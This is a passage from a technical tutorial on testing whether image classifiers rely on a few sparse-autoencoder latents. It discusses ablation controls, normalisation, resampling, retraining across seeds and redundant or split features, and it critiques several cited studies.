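With separate sets of 200 images, the correlation term disappears and the standard error is 0.20, over three times as large.

*NObSP* (2026) uses the paired design to compare heatmap methods, evaluating each on the same 200 images per classifier and dataset. The best method had an average area of 0.614 and the paper's own method had 0.600, a difference the paper describes as small compared with the variation between datasets and classifiers. *NObSP* also reports bootstrap intervals. For ablation curves, a bootstrap would draw images at random with replacement, keep each image's curves under both rankings together, and recompute the average difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

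Each draw should be an image, or a group of near-identical images, rather than a patch. Sharma evaluated each latent on its 50 most active patches, and each photograph supplies 49 patches, so several of the 50 could come from one photograph. Treating those patches as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Flip rates are especially imprecise in small samples. In 50 cases, none of Sharma's latent ablations changed the predicted class. Even if the cases were independent, that result would be compatible at the 95% level with a true flip rate of up to about 6%. The margin drops from the same 50 cases are much more informative.

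### Comparing classifiers

Raw margin drops can't be compared directly across classifiers. A drop of 2 may be most of the margin in one classifier and a small part of it in another. Doubling every logit of a classifier doubles its margins and margin drops without changing its predicted classes. The fraction of the baseline margin lost stays the same, so it is a better basis for comparison.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because deletion curves from different models aren't directly comparable if the models differ in calibration, meaning how well their predicted probabilities match how often they are right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) addresses this by rescaling each average curve by its own highest and lowest values before computing the area. This helps compare the shapes of curves, but it would be a bad choice for the ablation test because it removes the size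 of the drop. A margin that falls from 10 to 9 and one that falls from 10 to 0 would both become curves from 1 to 0.

Edin and colleagues found that the range of possible average drops varies widely between models. They tried every order of removing words from short reviews and recorded the highest average drop in the model's output that any order could produce. This upper limit was typically around 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Their solution is to place each score between the model's own limits:

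$$\frac{\bar{D} - \bar{D}_{min}}{\bar{D}_{max} - \bar{D}_{min}}$$

The four latents in the worked example can be removed in 24 possible orders. The lowest average drop is 0.75, from removing latents 3, 1, 2 and 4 in that order, and the highest is 4.125, from the contribution order. On a scale where the lowest average is 0 and the highest is 1, the activation order's average of 1.5 becomes 0.22.

Trying every order of 64 latents is impossible, but Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five partial orders at a time would take roughly 10,000 forward passes per limit. Five were enough on most of their datasets, but one dataset of news articles needed 1,000. Normalising changed which models scored best far more than which attribution methods scored best within a model, so Edin and colleagues consider it unnecessary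 for comparing methods on a single model.

This normalisation is useful for judging rankings, but it can remove the difference that the ablation test is meant to detect. Edin and colleagues give an example of two linear models with four inputs each. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output of the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the output of the second. Removing them in the correct order gives average drops of 0.75 and 0.90. Edin and colleagues treat this difference as a distortion because both rankings are perfect, and after normalising, both models score 1. But when the aim is to test whether a classifier relies on a few features, the difference is the result, since it arises because the second model depends mostly on one input. To compare concentration between classifiers, the experimenter should divide the drop by the baseline margin and leave the limits out.

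## Large drops and the controls they need

Removing a few latents can eliminate most of a margin because the prediction relied on them, but a large drop can also have other causes, such as a poor reconstruction or damage that would have lowered any margin. An early vision study of this kind, Lim and colleagues' December 2024 experiment on CLIP, included controls for some of these causes but not others.

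### Masking latents in CLIP

Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 latents, on the output of the eleventh of CLIP's twelve transformer layers. CLIP then classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with text descriptions of 1,000 classes and choosing the most similar. The researchers ranked latents separately for each class by the patch count described earlier, using only training images. Their "off top-k" mask sets the class's top $k$ latents to zero, while their "on top-k" mask sets all the others to zero. As controls, they masked the same number of latents chosen at random or from a ranking over the whole dataset.

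Accuracy fell as the researchers switched off more of a class's top latents and rose as they kept more of them, between the extremes already described (64.82% with every latent kept and 0.1% with none). Masking random latents or the top latents across the whole dataset made little difference until $k$ was large.

Both ends of an "off" curve are the same for every ranking, so they provide no information about the ranking. The far end also provides little evidence about reliance on a few features, because only about 149 latents are active at a typical position in the image, and switching off a class's top 1,000 could remove most of what is active there. The relevant evidence is the gap between the class curve and the control curves at small $k$.

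A footnote in the paper mentions adding a "reconstruction score" when the SAE's output replaces CLIP's activation, which makes the 64.82% slightly puzzling. If this score were the whole reconstruction error, keeping every latent would give $\hat{x} + e = x$, and accuracy would still be CLIP's original 68.25%. The 0.1% also suggests that the error was missing. With no latents and no error, CLIP's last layer receives the same activation, $b_{dec}$, for every photograph, so it chooses the same class every time and is right for one photograph in 1,000. Both figures therefore fit the masked-reconstruction form, in which the 64.82% baseline controls for distortion by the SAE.

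The same latents can also matter more to one classifier than to another. Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment with MaPLe, a version of CLIP with extra learned inputs to its image and text encoders. On half of the classes in a flower dataset, about 11 latents per class ranked highly in both models and almost none ranked highly in only one, but CLIP's accuracy was 56.32% and MaPLe's was 88.07%. Across the study's 11 datasets, MaPLe was also more accurate when both models kept the same number of latents. A large drop is therefore evidence about a particular classifier, including the text descriptions it compares images with, and may not occur in another classifier with nearly the same top-ranked latents.

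### Necessity and sufficiency

The "off" mask tests whether a set of latents is necessary, meaning that the prediction fails without it. The "on" mask tests whether the set is sufficient, meaning that the prediction holds with only that set. A set can have either property without the other. For example, if a late neuron responds fully to either the hump of a 747 or its four engines, each cue is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the neuron responds only when both are present, each cue is necessary but neither is sufficient.

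With an affine readout and a fixed rival, the two masks measure the same quantity. Let $C_S$ be the total contribution of a set $S$ to the margin, $m_0$ the baseline margin, and $m_{\varnothing}$ the margin with every latent removed. Then

$$m_{\text{off}} = m_0 - C_S, \qquad m_{\text{on}} = m_{\varnothing} + C_S$$

The set is necessary for the predicted class if $C_S > m_0$, and sufficient if $C_S > -m_{\varnothing}$. The second condition can be very easy to meet. If 40 latents each contribute 0.25 to a margin of 10, and the margin with no latents is zero, any one of them is sufficient because it gives the target a lead of 0.25, even though it supplies only 2.5% of the margin. High accuracy under an "on" mask is therefore weak evidence of concentration unless the kept latents also restore most of the margin. Sufficiency is harder to meet with 1,000 classes because the kept latents have to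 put the target ahead of every rival.

The "on" mask in the CLIP experiment may also have leaked the correct label, because Lim and colleagues appear to have applied the mask for each photograph's true class. Suppose CLIP mistakes a husky for a malamute. The husky mask deletes the latents specific to malamutes, so it could correct the mistake without showing anything about what CLIP relied on. An experimenter can check for this by applying the malamute mask to photographs of huskies. If CLIP then labels them malamutes, the mask is determining the label.

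This is less of a problem for the "off" mask, because the test is meant to remove evidence for the true class. The "off" mask also leaves most of the code unchanged when $k$ is small, whereas the "on" mask at $k = 10$ removes nearly all of it.

### Comparing with latents that were active

Removing any part of an activation may hurt the prediction. The usual control is to remove randomly chosen latents, but drawing them from the whole dictionary makes this control almost worthless, because most of them are already at zero and removing them changes nothing.

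A short calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose $A$ latents are active out of a dictionary of $H$, they contribute a total of $C$ to the margin, the readout is affine and the rival stays the same. The average drop from removing $k$ random latents is

$$\frac{k}{A}\,C \;\text{ if drawn from the active latents}, \qquad \frac{k}{H}\,C \;\text{ if drawn from the dictionary}$$

PatchSAE has 49,152 latents, of which about 149 are active at a position. If the active latents contribute 10 to the margin in total, removing ten random active latents lowers it by 0.67 on average, while removing ten random latents from the whole dictionary lowers it by 0.002, about 330 times less. The ratio is smaller for a whole image, because more latents are active somewhere in the image than at any one position. Still, the random curve in the CLIP experiment would have stayed nearly flat at small $k$ even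 if the class latents were no more important than other active ones.

The dataset-wide ranking is a better control because its latents are active on many images, so removing them changes the activation. Accuracy still barely fell at small $k$, which is some evidence that the top latents in the class rankings are particularly important. But removing one set of latents may have taken away more of the activation than removing the other.

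A proper control draws random latents from those active on the same image, leaves out the top-ranked set, and matches the amount removed. Matching each latent's energy, $a_j = z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$, isn't quite enough. The length of the combined vector also depends on the angles between the decoder directions:

$$\lVert v \rVert^2 = \sum_j a_j^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \cos\theta_{ij}$$

The sum of ten vectors of length 1 has a length of about 3.2 if they are at right angles to each other, and 10 if they all point the same way. The control should therefore match $\lVert v \rVert$, the length of the total vector removed, as well as the number of latents where possible. If the latents are ranked by activation, there may be no other ten that remove as much. The control can use more than ten latents to match $\lVert v \rVert$, though the number of latents will then differ.

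Active latents are better controls than random vectors of the right length because they are part of what the network produced for that image. Subtracting a random vector is too weak a control because, in 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the direction that changes the margin fastest.

The experimenter can repeat the random draw, say, 99 times and compare the real drop with the random ones. If the real drop is larger than all 99, the top-ranked latents have an unusually large effect for a set of that size. The prediction may still not be concentrated in them, because each could contribute only slightly more than average. The size of the difference shows how concentrated it is. If ablating the top ten of 64 active latents removes 8 from a margin of 10, and ablating random sets of ten removes about 1.6, the concentration is substantial.

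### Damage to other classes

An ablation may also lower the target's margin by damaging the network generally. To test for this, researchers can remove the same latents from photographs of other classes and measure how the margins change.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, developed a measure of this kind for language models, called Targeted Probe Perturbation. They choose a few related classes of text and train a linear probe to recognise each one from the model's activations. They then score every latent for every class by

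$$(d_j \cdot P_c)\,(\bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-})$$

where $P_c$ is the probe's weight vector, and the two averages are the latent's mean activation on texts inside and outside the class. This is like the contribution $c_j$, with a difference between averages in place of the activation on one input. It gives a low score to a latent that is equally active on every class.

Next, they set the top latents for class $i$ to zero and measure the accuracy of the probe for class $j$. If $A_j$ is that probe's accuracy before the ablation and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy afterwards, the damage is $\Delta_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$. The score compares damage to the intended class with damage to the others:

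$$S = \max_i \Delta_{i,i} \;-\; \max_{i \neq j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

This version of the score follows the paper's description in words, because the paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order and would give a successful ablation a negative score. The score takes the largest value of each kind, so one well-isolated class can raise it by itself. For the ablation test, it is better to report the whole table of $\Delta_{i,j}$, using margin drops instead of accuracy losses.

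Karvonen and colleagues used the score to compare SAEs. They removed up to 50 latents from SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs isolated classes better than standard ReLU SAEs. Scores also rose during training, reaching 80% of their final value after 10% of training for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and after 31% for standard ones. If an ablation damages several classes at once, the cause may therefore be an undertrained SAE or an unsuitable type of SAE, rather than features that the classes share.

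The useful comparisons for a 747 ablation are with other classes on which the ablated latents are active, such as other airliners. A latent that is inactive on photographs of butterflies can't lower their margins, so a drop of zero there is no evidence that the ablation is well targeted. The random control has the same weakness. Suppose removing ten latents lowers the margin by 5 on photographs of 747s. A drop of 0.5 on photographs of 767s would suggest a targeted effect, while a drop of 4 would suggest either general damage or the loss of evidence that the classifier uses for both classes. If removing matched random latents also lowers both margins by about 4, general damage is the better explanation.

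*SALVE* describes a latent shared by several classes in a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) trained to recognise ten classes of object. The latent was active on towers, and responded to both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected. The study suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other cues, such as steeples and stained glass. Suppressing the latent also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. This pattern doesn't look like general damage, which would be unlikely to help one class and spare another on which the latent is active.

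### Selection and held-out images

Ranking latents and testing their ablation on the same images can exaggerate the drop when the experimenter averages over images to make a claim about the class. A claim about a single image doesn't have this problem, because the image's logits after an ablation have no sampling error.

Suppose 64 latents each have an average effect of zero over the class, with a standard deviation of 1 between photographs. When each latent's effect is averaged over 20 photographs, the measured averages have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the ten largest will average about 0.34 by chance. If the effects add up, removing those ten latents lowers the average margin on the same 20 photographs by about 3.4. The expected drop on new photographs is zero.

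Researchers should choose the top-ranked latents using one set of images, then measure the drop from ablating them on another. Lim and colleagues did this when they ranked latents on training images. Near-duplicates should stay on the same side of the split, since two frames of the same aircraft on the same runway are far from independent.

If the experimenter ranks latents separately for each image, the check has to be different, because there is no single list to reuse on other images. The experimenter can instead rank the latents for another target by the same method and compare the drops. For example, on a photograph of a 747, the experimenter can remove the ten latents that contribute most to "767". If that lowers the 747's margin about as much as removing the original list did, the original list wasn't specific to the 747.

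Selection can also happen between SAEs. A researcher who trains ten SAEs and reports only the one with the steepest curve has used the result to choose the evidence. The researcher should choose the SAE before the test or report all ten curves.

### Activations the network never meets

Setting latents to zero can produce an activation unlike any that the late layers received in training. Photographs that don't activate the hump latent are common, but a code that contains the engines, landing gear and windows of a 747 without its fuselage may never occur. The late layers could respond arbitrarily to such a code, so the margin might collapse because the input is unusual rather than because the ablation removed evidence. This problem is separate from the rescaling that normalization causes.

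Mean ablation avoids the zeros but can create another unnatural code. A latent that is active on 2% of images, with an activation of 10 when it is, has an average of 0.2. In practice its activation might never be close to 0.2. Resampling is often better. The experimenter picks another image as a donor and copies over its activations $z'_j$ for the latents in question:

$$v_{res} = \sum_{j \in S} (z_j - z'_j)\, d_j$$

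Each draw should take all its replacement values from one donor, so that latents that usually occur together still do. Across many donors, the latent in this example is zero in about 98% of draws and near 10 in the rest, which matches its natural behaviour. The combination of donated and original activations can still be unusual, so resampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The average of $v_{res}$ over donors is the vector that mean ablation removes, if the mean comes from the same images. Resampling and mean ablation therefore give the same average drop if the readout is affine and the rival never changes. A difference between the two averages suggests nonlinear layers or a change of rival. An affine readout also applies the same map to familiar and unfamiliar activations, so the objection about strange inputs mainly concerns SAEs earlier in the network.

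If zero ablation lowers the margin by 6 and resampling lowers it by 5.5, unusual activations probably don't explain the drop. If resampling lowers it by only 1, the result is harder to interpret. Zeroing may have disrupted the late layers with unusual activations, or the donors may have contained the same feature, so resampling restored it. The donors' activations show which is more likely. Donors from the whole dataset are suitable for testing whether the feature matters at all, while photographs of the rival class are better for testing why the classifier preferred the 747 to the 767.

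### How concentration depends on the dictionary

A drop can pass all these controls and still depend on how the SAE divides the activation. Suppose a classifier uses one direction that contributes 6 to the margin. One SAE represents the direction with a single latent, and another spreads it over three latents that contribute 2 each. Removing the top latent lowers the margin by 6 with the first SAE and by 2 with the second, although the classifier and the evidence are the same.

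The results in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* look like an example of this. The SAEs were trained on DINOv2 features from short clips of people handling objects, with 174 kinds of action to recognise. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, 64 of them active at each patch. Readers can use the full results to compare the standard SAE with the "temporal" one, whose latents tend to stay active across frames, when the same number of latents is removed from each.

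| Latents removed | Standard SAE, top-ranked | Standard SAE, random | Temporal SAE, top-ranked | Temporal SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Removing the ten top-ranked latents lowered accuracy by one percentage point with the standard SAE and by 9.3 points with the temporal SAE. Removing 90 more narrowed this gap and restored over half of the accuracy lost with the temporal SAE. The study attributes a similar recovery in the standard SAE to interactions between latents with positive and negative weights, which the ranking mixes because it sorts by absolute weight. The temporal SAE's predictions could therefore seem highly or only moderately concentrated in a few latents, depending on which $k$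 (number of latents removed) a researcher reports.

The design limits what the comparison shows about classifiers in three ways. Each SAE had its own probe reading its latents, so the dictionary and the classifier changed together. Ranking by the probe's weights also ignores how active each latent is. A weakly active latent may need a large weight to have any influence, so this ranking might suit one SAE better than another. Finally, the researchers chose the checkpoint of each variant that was most sensitive to ablation, which favours variants that had several settings to choose from.

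The random control is also weak, since most of the latents it draws are inactive at any given patch. Removing random latents has more effect when the set is larger. With a third SAE, which ties together the codes of neighbouring patches, removing the top 500 latents cut accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%, while removing 500 random ones cut it to 14.9%. So removing that many latents at random was enough to produce 4.4 points of the 10.8-point drop, even without matching them for activity.

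A cleaner experiment would train one linear classifier on DINOv2's own features and pass reconstructions from each SAE through it. The weights $w_c$ would then be the same for every SAE, so any difference between the ablation curves would come from the SAEs. The experimenter would still have to check that the reconstructions give similar baseline margins, since the temporal SAE reconstructs the features less accurately.

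A dictionary with random directions can support predictions about as accurate as those from a learned dictionary. As a control, the same researchers trained an SAE whose decoder stayed at its random starting values. It captured only 57.8% of the variance in features averaged over each clip, compared with 91.0% for an SAE with a learned decoder, but probes on the two SAEs' latents were 19.6% and 19.7% accurate, respectively. Good accuracy from a set of latents is therefore poor evidence that the SAE found the network's own features. Running the ablation test on an SAE with a random decoder would show how much concentration arises from sparse coding alone.

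### Retraining the SAE

Retraining the same kind of SAE from a different random start usually gives different latents. If a large drop disappears with the retrained SAE, it was a property of one training run. Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about how often to expect this.

*SALVE* retrained its autoencoder ten times and suppressed the "church" latent from each run. The learned latents varied, but accuracy on churches fell in much the same way every time. The study doesn't set latents to zero, however. It shrinks the weights of the classifier's final layer. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation coordinate $j$ to class $i$, and $D_{jl}$ is coordinate $j$ of latent $l$'s decoder direction, the edited weight is

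$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|D_{jl}|\big)$$

The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. This edit also weakens any other latent that uses the same coordinates. A large enough $\alpha$ zeroes every weight from a coordinate that the direction touches, so a class is likely to fail eventually whichever latent the experimenter picks. The informative results are the strength at which churches fail and that other classes still do well at that strength.

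The setting was also favourable because there were only ten classes, each with one dominant latent, and the experimenter could identify that latent again after every run. Two quite different interventions, one of which rewrites weights using a single example, also reduced accuracy on the chosen class to near zero. So this outcome is easy to produce and may not depend much on which latents the SAE learned.

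Li's study of ablations across seeds used a stricter test. It trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Every sampled latent got a partner in each of the other four, chosen so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated the latent and its partner separately. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the pair passes when

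$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

with both sums taken over the test images. In other words, the two changes may differ by at most half the size of the first.

| Setting | Latents active per token | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
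| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. The pairs that did pass therefore reflect real agreement, but most pairs in the first setting failed. Splitting a latent's role among several others doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Li replaced the single partner with a fitted combination of latents from the second SAE, only 41 to 62 more of the 2,560 pairs in each setting passed.

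Similar directions don't guarantee similar ablations, because the two latents may be active on different tokens. Li shows this with an error measured at the SAE's own layer, which for directions of length one equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Consider two pairs of latents, both with equal strengths and $c = 0.98$. The error is 0.24 for a pair with $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.43 for a pair with $\rho = 0.8$, so only the first would meet a limit of 0.25, even though the decoder directions are equally similar in both pairs.

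The studies don't really contradict each other. *SALVE* identifies a class's dominant latent separately in each SAE and checks one class's accuracy. Li samples latents regardless of their importance to any class and requires the ablations to change the whole output in nearly the same way. Retraining an SAE could easily recover a pattern the classifier strongly depends on, even if it doesn't recover most of the dictionary.

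Li's criterion doesn't guarantee equal margin drops. If a linear readout uses a direction $u$, and the first ablation's change $\delta$ has a cosine of 0.2 with it, the margin changes by $0.2\,\lVert u \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$. The second ablation's change may differ from $\delta$ by half of $\lVert \delta \rVert$. If that difference lies along $u$, it can change the margin by up to $0.5\,\lVert u \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, which is enough to reverse the effect. A pair can also fail the criterion because of differences that don't affect the readout.

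The ablation results therefore need to be compared across retrained SAEs. To test a claim that a prediction relies on a few latents, whichever they are, the experimenter can retrain the SAE several times, repeat the ranking and removal, and compare the curves without matching individual latents. A claim about a particular latent also requires finding the matching latent in each new SAE and showing that removing it lowers the margin by a similar amount.

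### From a direction to a label

Even a drop that persists after retraining shows only that the classifier uses a direction. Claiming that the classifier relies on landing gear in photographs also requires evidence that landing gear is what activates the latent.

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the images or patches where it is most active. In a vision transformer this can easily mislead, because the trigger may be outside the active patch, as Han and colleagues showed. For example, a latent might be active over an aircraft's wheels because of the shape of the aircraft's nose. Labeling it "wheels" would be wrong, but ablating it would lower the margin just as much as if the label were right.

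A latent's label can also be wrong for datasets other than the one it was based on. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on ImageNet and used the same latents on ten other datasets, including one of satellite photographs. One latent that responded to hockey and skating in ImageNet was only weakly active on flowers and pets, and the images that activated it most there had no clear connection to hockey or skating. Its ImageNet label would poorly describe what it did in those datasets.

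Automatic labelling doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether latents were related to gender or to a profession, based on the texts that activated them most and the words they promoted. After they refined the instructions, the model's agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for professions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores were similar with and without using these judgements to filter the latents, with a correlation of 0.88, so an ablation can work well even when the latents lack convincing labels.

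Testing the label requires changing the image. The experimenter can paint out the landing gear, leaving the rest of the aircraft unchanged, and check whether the latent's activation falls. A second run can then restore the latent to its original activation while the landing gear stays hidden. The share of the lost margin that returns indicates how much of the landing gear's effect on the prediction passes through the latent.

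Sharma's results suggest how large the effect through that other route can be. For the 737 landing-gear latent, blurring its most active patch lowered the margin about twelve times as much as setting the latent to zero at every grid position. The blur also hid whatever else was in the patch and may have introduced artefacts. Attributing the blur's whole effect to the latent would greatly overestimate how much the classifier relies on it.

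## Small drops and the explanations they leave open

If removing the top latents barely changes the margin, the classifier may be using many features, none of which matters much alone. But the drop can also be small because other latents compensated for the ones removed, or because the ablation did not remove the evidence the classifier uses. Sharma's aircraft study measured very small drops, and its design leaves several explanations open.

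### The aircraft study

Sharma's aircraft classifier is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network, fine-tuned on part of a dataset of 10,000 photographs. Of the SAE's 8,192 latents, Sharma shortlisted the 100 with the strongest top activations, then picked eight by eye to cover a range of parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. The experiments used the 50 test patches that most activated each latent, 400 cases in all.

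| Intervention | Margin drop | Margin drop, random control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent removed at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Latent removed at all 49 positions | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% |
| One patch blurred | 0.623 | 0.110 | 1.5% |
| 3 × 3 patches blurred | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22.0% |

Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is probably spread across many latents and positions. The study is a single-author preprint on one classifier, one dataset and one SAE, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Even for this classifier, whether the result supports the conclusion depends on the study's design.

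The drop of 0.007 is weak evidence, because each latent could still be active at the other 48 positions. Removing the latents at every position had about 16 times the effect.

The drop of 0.113 is more informative. The larger blur lowered the margin by 4.909 on average but changed only 22% of predictions, so a typical margin was probably at least 5. One of these latents would then supply about 2% of the margin, and it would take about 44 to supply all of it. Only the averaging, a normalization step and a linear readout come after the SAE, so the latents' contributions nearly add up and little could hide the effect of any one of them.

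These eight latents therefore probably matter little on these photographs, but some of the other 8,184, such as ones that nobody can interpret, might contribute far more. Sharma also removed latents only one at a time, and acknowledges that this may underestimate the role of a concept that several latents represent.

The random controls add little, because Sharma doesn't say whether the random latents were active. In Li's SAEs, a random latent is inactive on 91% to 98% of tokens.

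The comparison with blurring is the weakest part of the case for distributed evidence. Blurring a 3 × 3 region, which covers nine of the 49 grid positions, disturbs every latent that responds to anything there. Even blurring a random region of that size lowered the margin by 1.106, about ten times as much as removing a chosen latent everywhere. So the gap between the drop from blurring the chosen region (4.909) and the drop from removing a chosen latent (0.113) could be just as large if the evidence in the region came from only three latents.

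The two measures also rank the latents differently. Of the eight, the latent for flap track fairings (the pods under an airliner's wing) had the largest drop from the larger blur, 6.294, but a drop of 0.000 from ablation. The biplane-strut latent had the smallest drop from the blur, 3.371, but the second-largest from ablation, 0.186.

A better test would be to encode the blurred photograph and use the nearly linear readout to calculate how much each latent's change contributed to the lost margin. If three latents accounted for most of the loss, the evidence in that region would be concentrated after all. To test the whole photograph, an experimenter could rank every active latent by its contribution and remove them cumulatively.

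### Redundant latents

Removing latents one at a time can miss even complete reliance. Suppose a late unit computes

$$f(z_1, z_2) = \min(1,\; z_1 + z_2)$$

and both latents have an activation of 1. The unit saturates, meaning that its output stops rising once the sum reaches 1.

| Latents removed | $z_1 + z_2$ | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
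| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either latent alone doesn't change the unit's output, but removing both eliminates it. A gradient ranking also fails here, because the unit is on a plateau and both latents score zero. Integrated gradients does better. As the two activations rise together from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each latent scores 0.5.

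Redundancy is different from distributed evidence, although both produce small drops when latents are removed singly. If 50 latents each add 0.1 to a margin, removing ten of them lowers it by 1, which is the sum of their separate drops. With redundant latents, the joint drop is larger than the sum. For two latents, the difference is

$$I = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

where $D_{12}$ is the drop from removing both. It is 1 for the saturating unit and 0 for purely additive evidence. A change of rival can also make it positive, so the experimenter should calculate it from the lead over the original rival. In Sharma's network, the nearly linear readout has no unit that saturates like this, so redundancy of this kind is an unlikely explanation for the small drops there.

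Joint ablation requires choosing which latents to remove together. With 64 active latents, testing all 2,016 pairs is practical for one image, but there are 41,664 triples. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes more generally that when several causes are each sufficient, some search over sets of components may be necessary, and it isn't clear where to look.

One way to narrow the search is to start with every latent at zero and add them back. In the example, adding either latent restores the full output. *MinShap* (2026), which proposes a framework for detecting redundant features, defines the relevant quantity as

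$$VI_j^S = \mathbb{E}\big[f_{S \cup \{j\}}(X) - f_S(X)\big]$$

This is the average amount that latent $j$ adds to the output when the latents in $S$ are already present. For latent 1 in the example, it is 1 if $S$ is empty and 0 if $S$ contains latent 2.

*MinShap* also assumes that if a latent adds nothing to one set, it will add nothing to any larger set. This would shorten the search considerably, but the assumption fails for latents that only have an effect together. If a unit computes $\max(0, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, latent 1 adds nothing by itself but adds 1 when latent 2 is present. According to the framework's description, interactions between latents can break the assumption.

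### A claim of redundancy in chest X-rays

A small drop doesn't by itself show redundancy. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied attention heads rather than SAE latents, but the same reasoning applies. They looked for a head that attends to the text hospitals stamp in the corner of chest X-rays, because a classifier might use that text as a shortcut. One head in a pretrained vision transformer, L8H10, focused on the corner in 123 of 200 images. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77.

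They then set the head to zero in a classifier that someone else had fine-tuned to recognise five chest findings. They repeated the test with two more heads removed as well.

| Heads removed | All images | Images where L8H10 focused on the corner | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| L8H10 and two others | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

The figures are the shares of predictions that changed. (The last two figures in the bottom row imply 10.5% overall, so one of the three is slightly off.) Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the annotations redundantly, in more heads than the three they removed. They also argue that the result rules out a weak signal.

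The results don't support this conclusion over the simpler one that the classifier makes little use of the annotations. If the three heads had been compensating for one another, removing them together should have affected the annotated images most, but predictions changed at about the same rate in both groups. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The figures are compatible with predictions changing anywhere from about 11 percentage points less often to 7 points more often on the annotated images.

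Muhumuza and Kalenzi also didn't show that either of the two extra heads reads annotations. They included them because their attention was narrowly focused. Neither places more than about 9% of its attention on any single patch, compared with 35% for L8H10. The study reports no control with three random heads, so any three might change 10% of predictions.

The painting experiment shows what affects L8H10's attention, but a head can attend to text that has no effect on the classifier's output. A more direct test would be to paint over the annotations and measure the change in the classifier's margins. If the margins fell, the classifier would be using the annotations, and it would make sense to search for more heads that carry information about them. If the margins stayed the same, the classifier would not be relying on the annotations, so redundancy could not be hiding such reliance.

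### One feature split over several latents

The earlier example of a direction spread over three latents assumed that all three are active together, so removing any one of them has only part of the effect. If they are active on different photographs, removing one has its full effect on the images where it is active, but the average effect over the class is still smaller. For example, an SAE might have one latent for a 747's hump seen from the left and another for the hump seen from the right. Removing only the first would leave the margin unchanged on half the photographs.

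Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied splitting by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, mostly eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents. They linked latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold. Often, several latents in a larger SAE were finer versions of one latent in a smaller SAE.

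The experimenter can use these links to choose which latents to ablate together. This involves training a small SAE on the same activations, finding all the latents in the larger SAE that match a given latent in the small one, and removing them together. The matching threshold must be chosen carefully, since Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploratory analysis.

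Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions can miss some split features. Leask and colleagues describe a small SAE with three latents for colours and three for shapes, and a larger one with nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". The larger SAE has no latent for blue alone. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and equally long, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would put them in different groups. Ablating the "blue square" latent would also remove the evidence for a square, which could make the classifier seem to rely on blue more than it does.

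A probe can find splits that the directions miss. The experimenter trains it to recognise the feature from one latent, then two, then three, and checks for a jump in accuracy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the first letters of words. The probe for "L" improved markedly with a second latent, because one latent was active on words with a capital L and the other on words with a lowercase l. The latents that produce the jump should be ablated together.

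### Absorption

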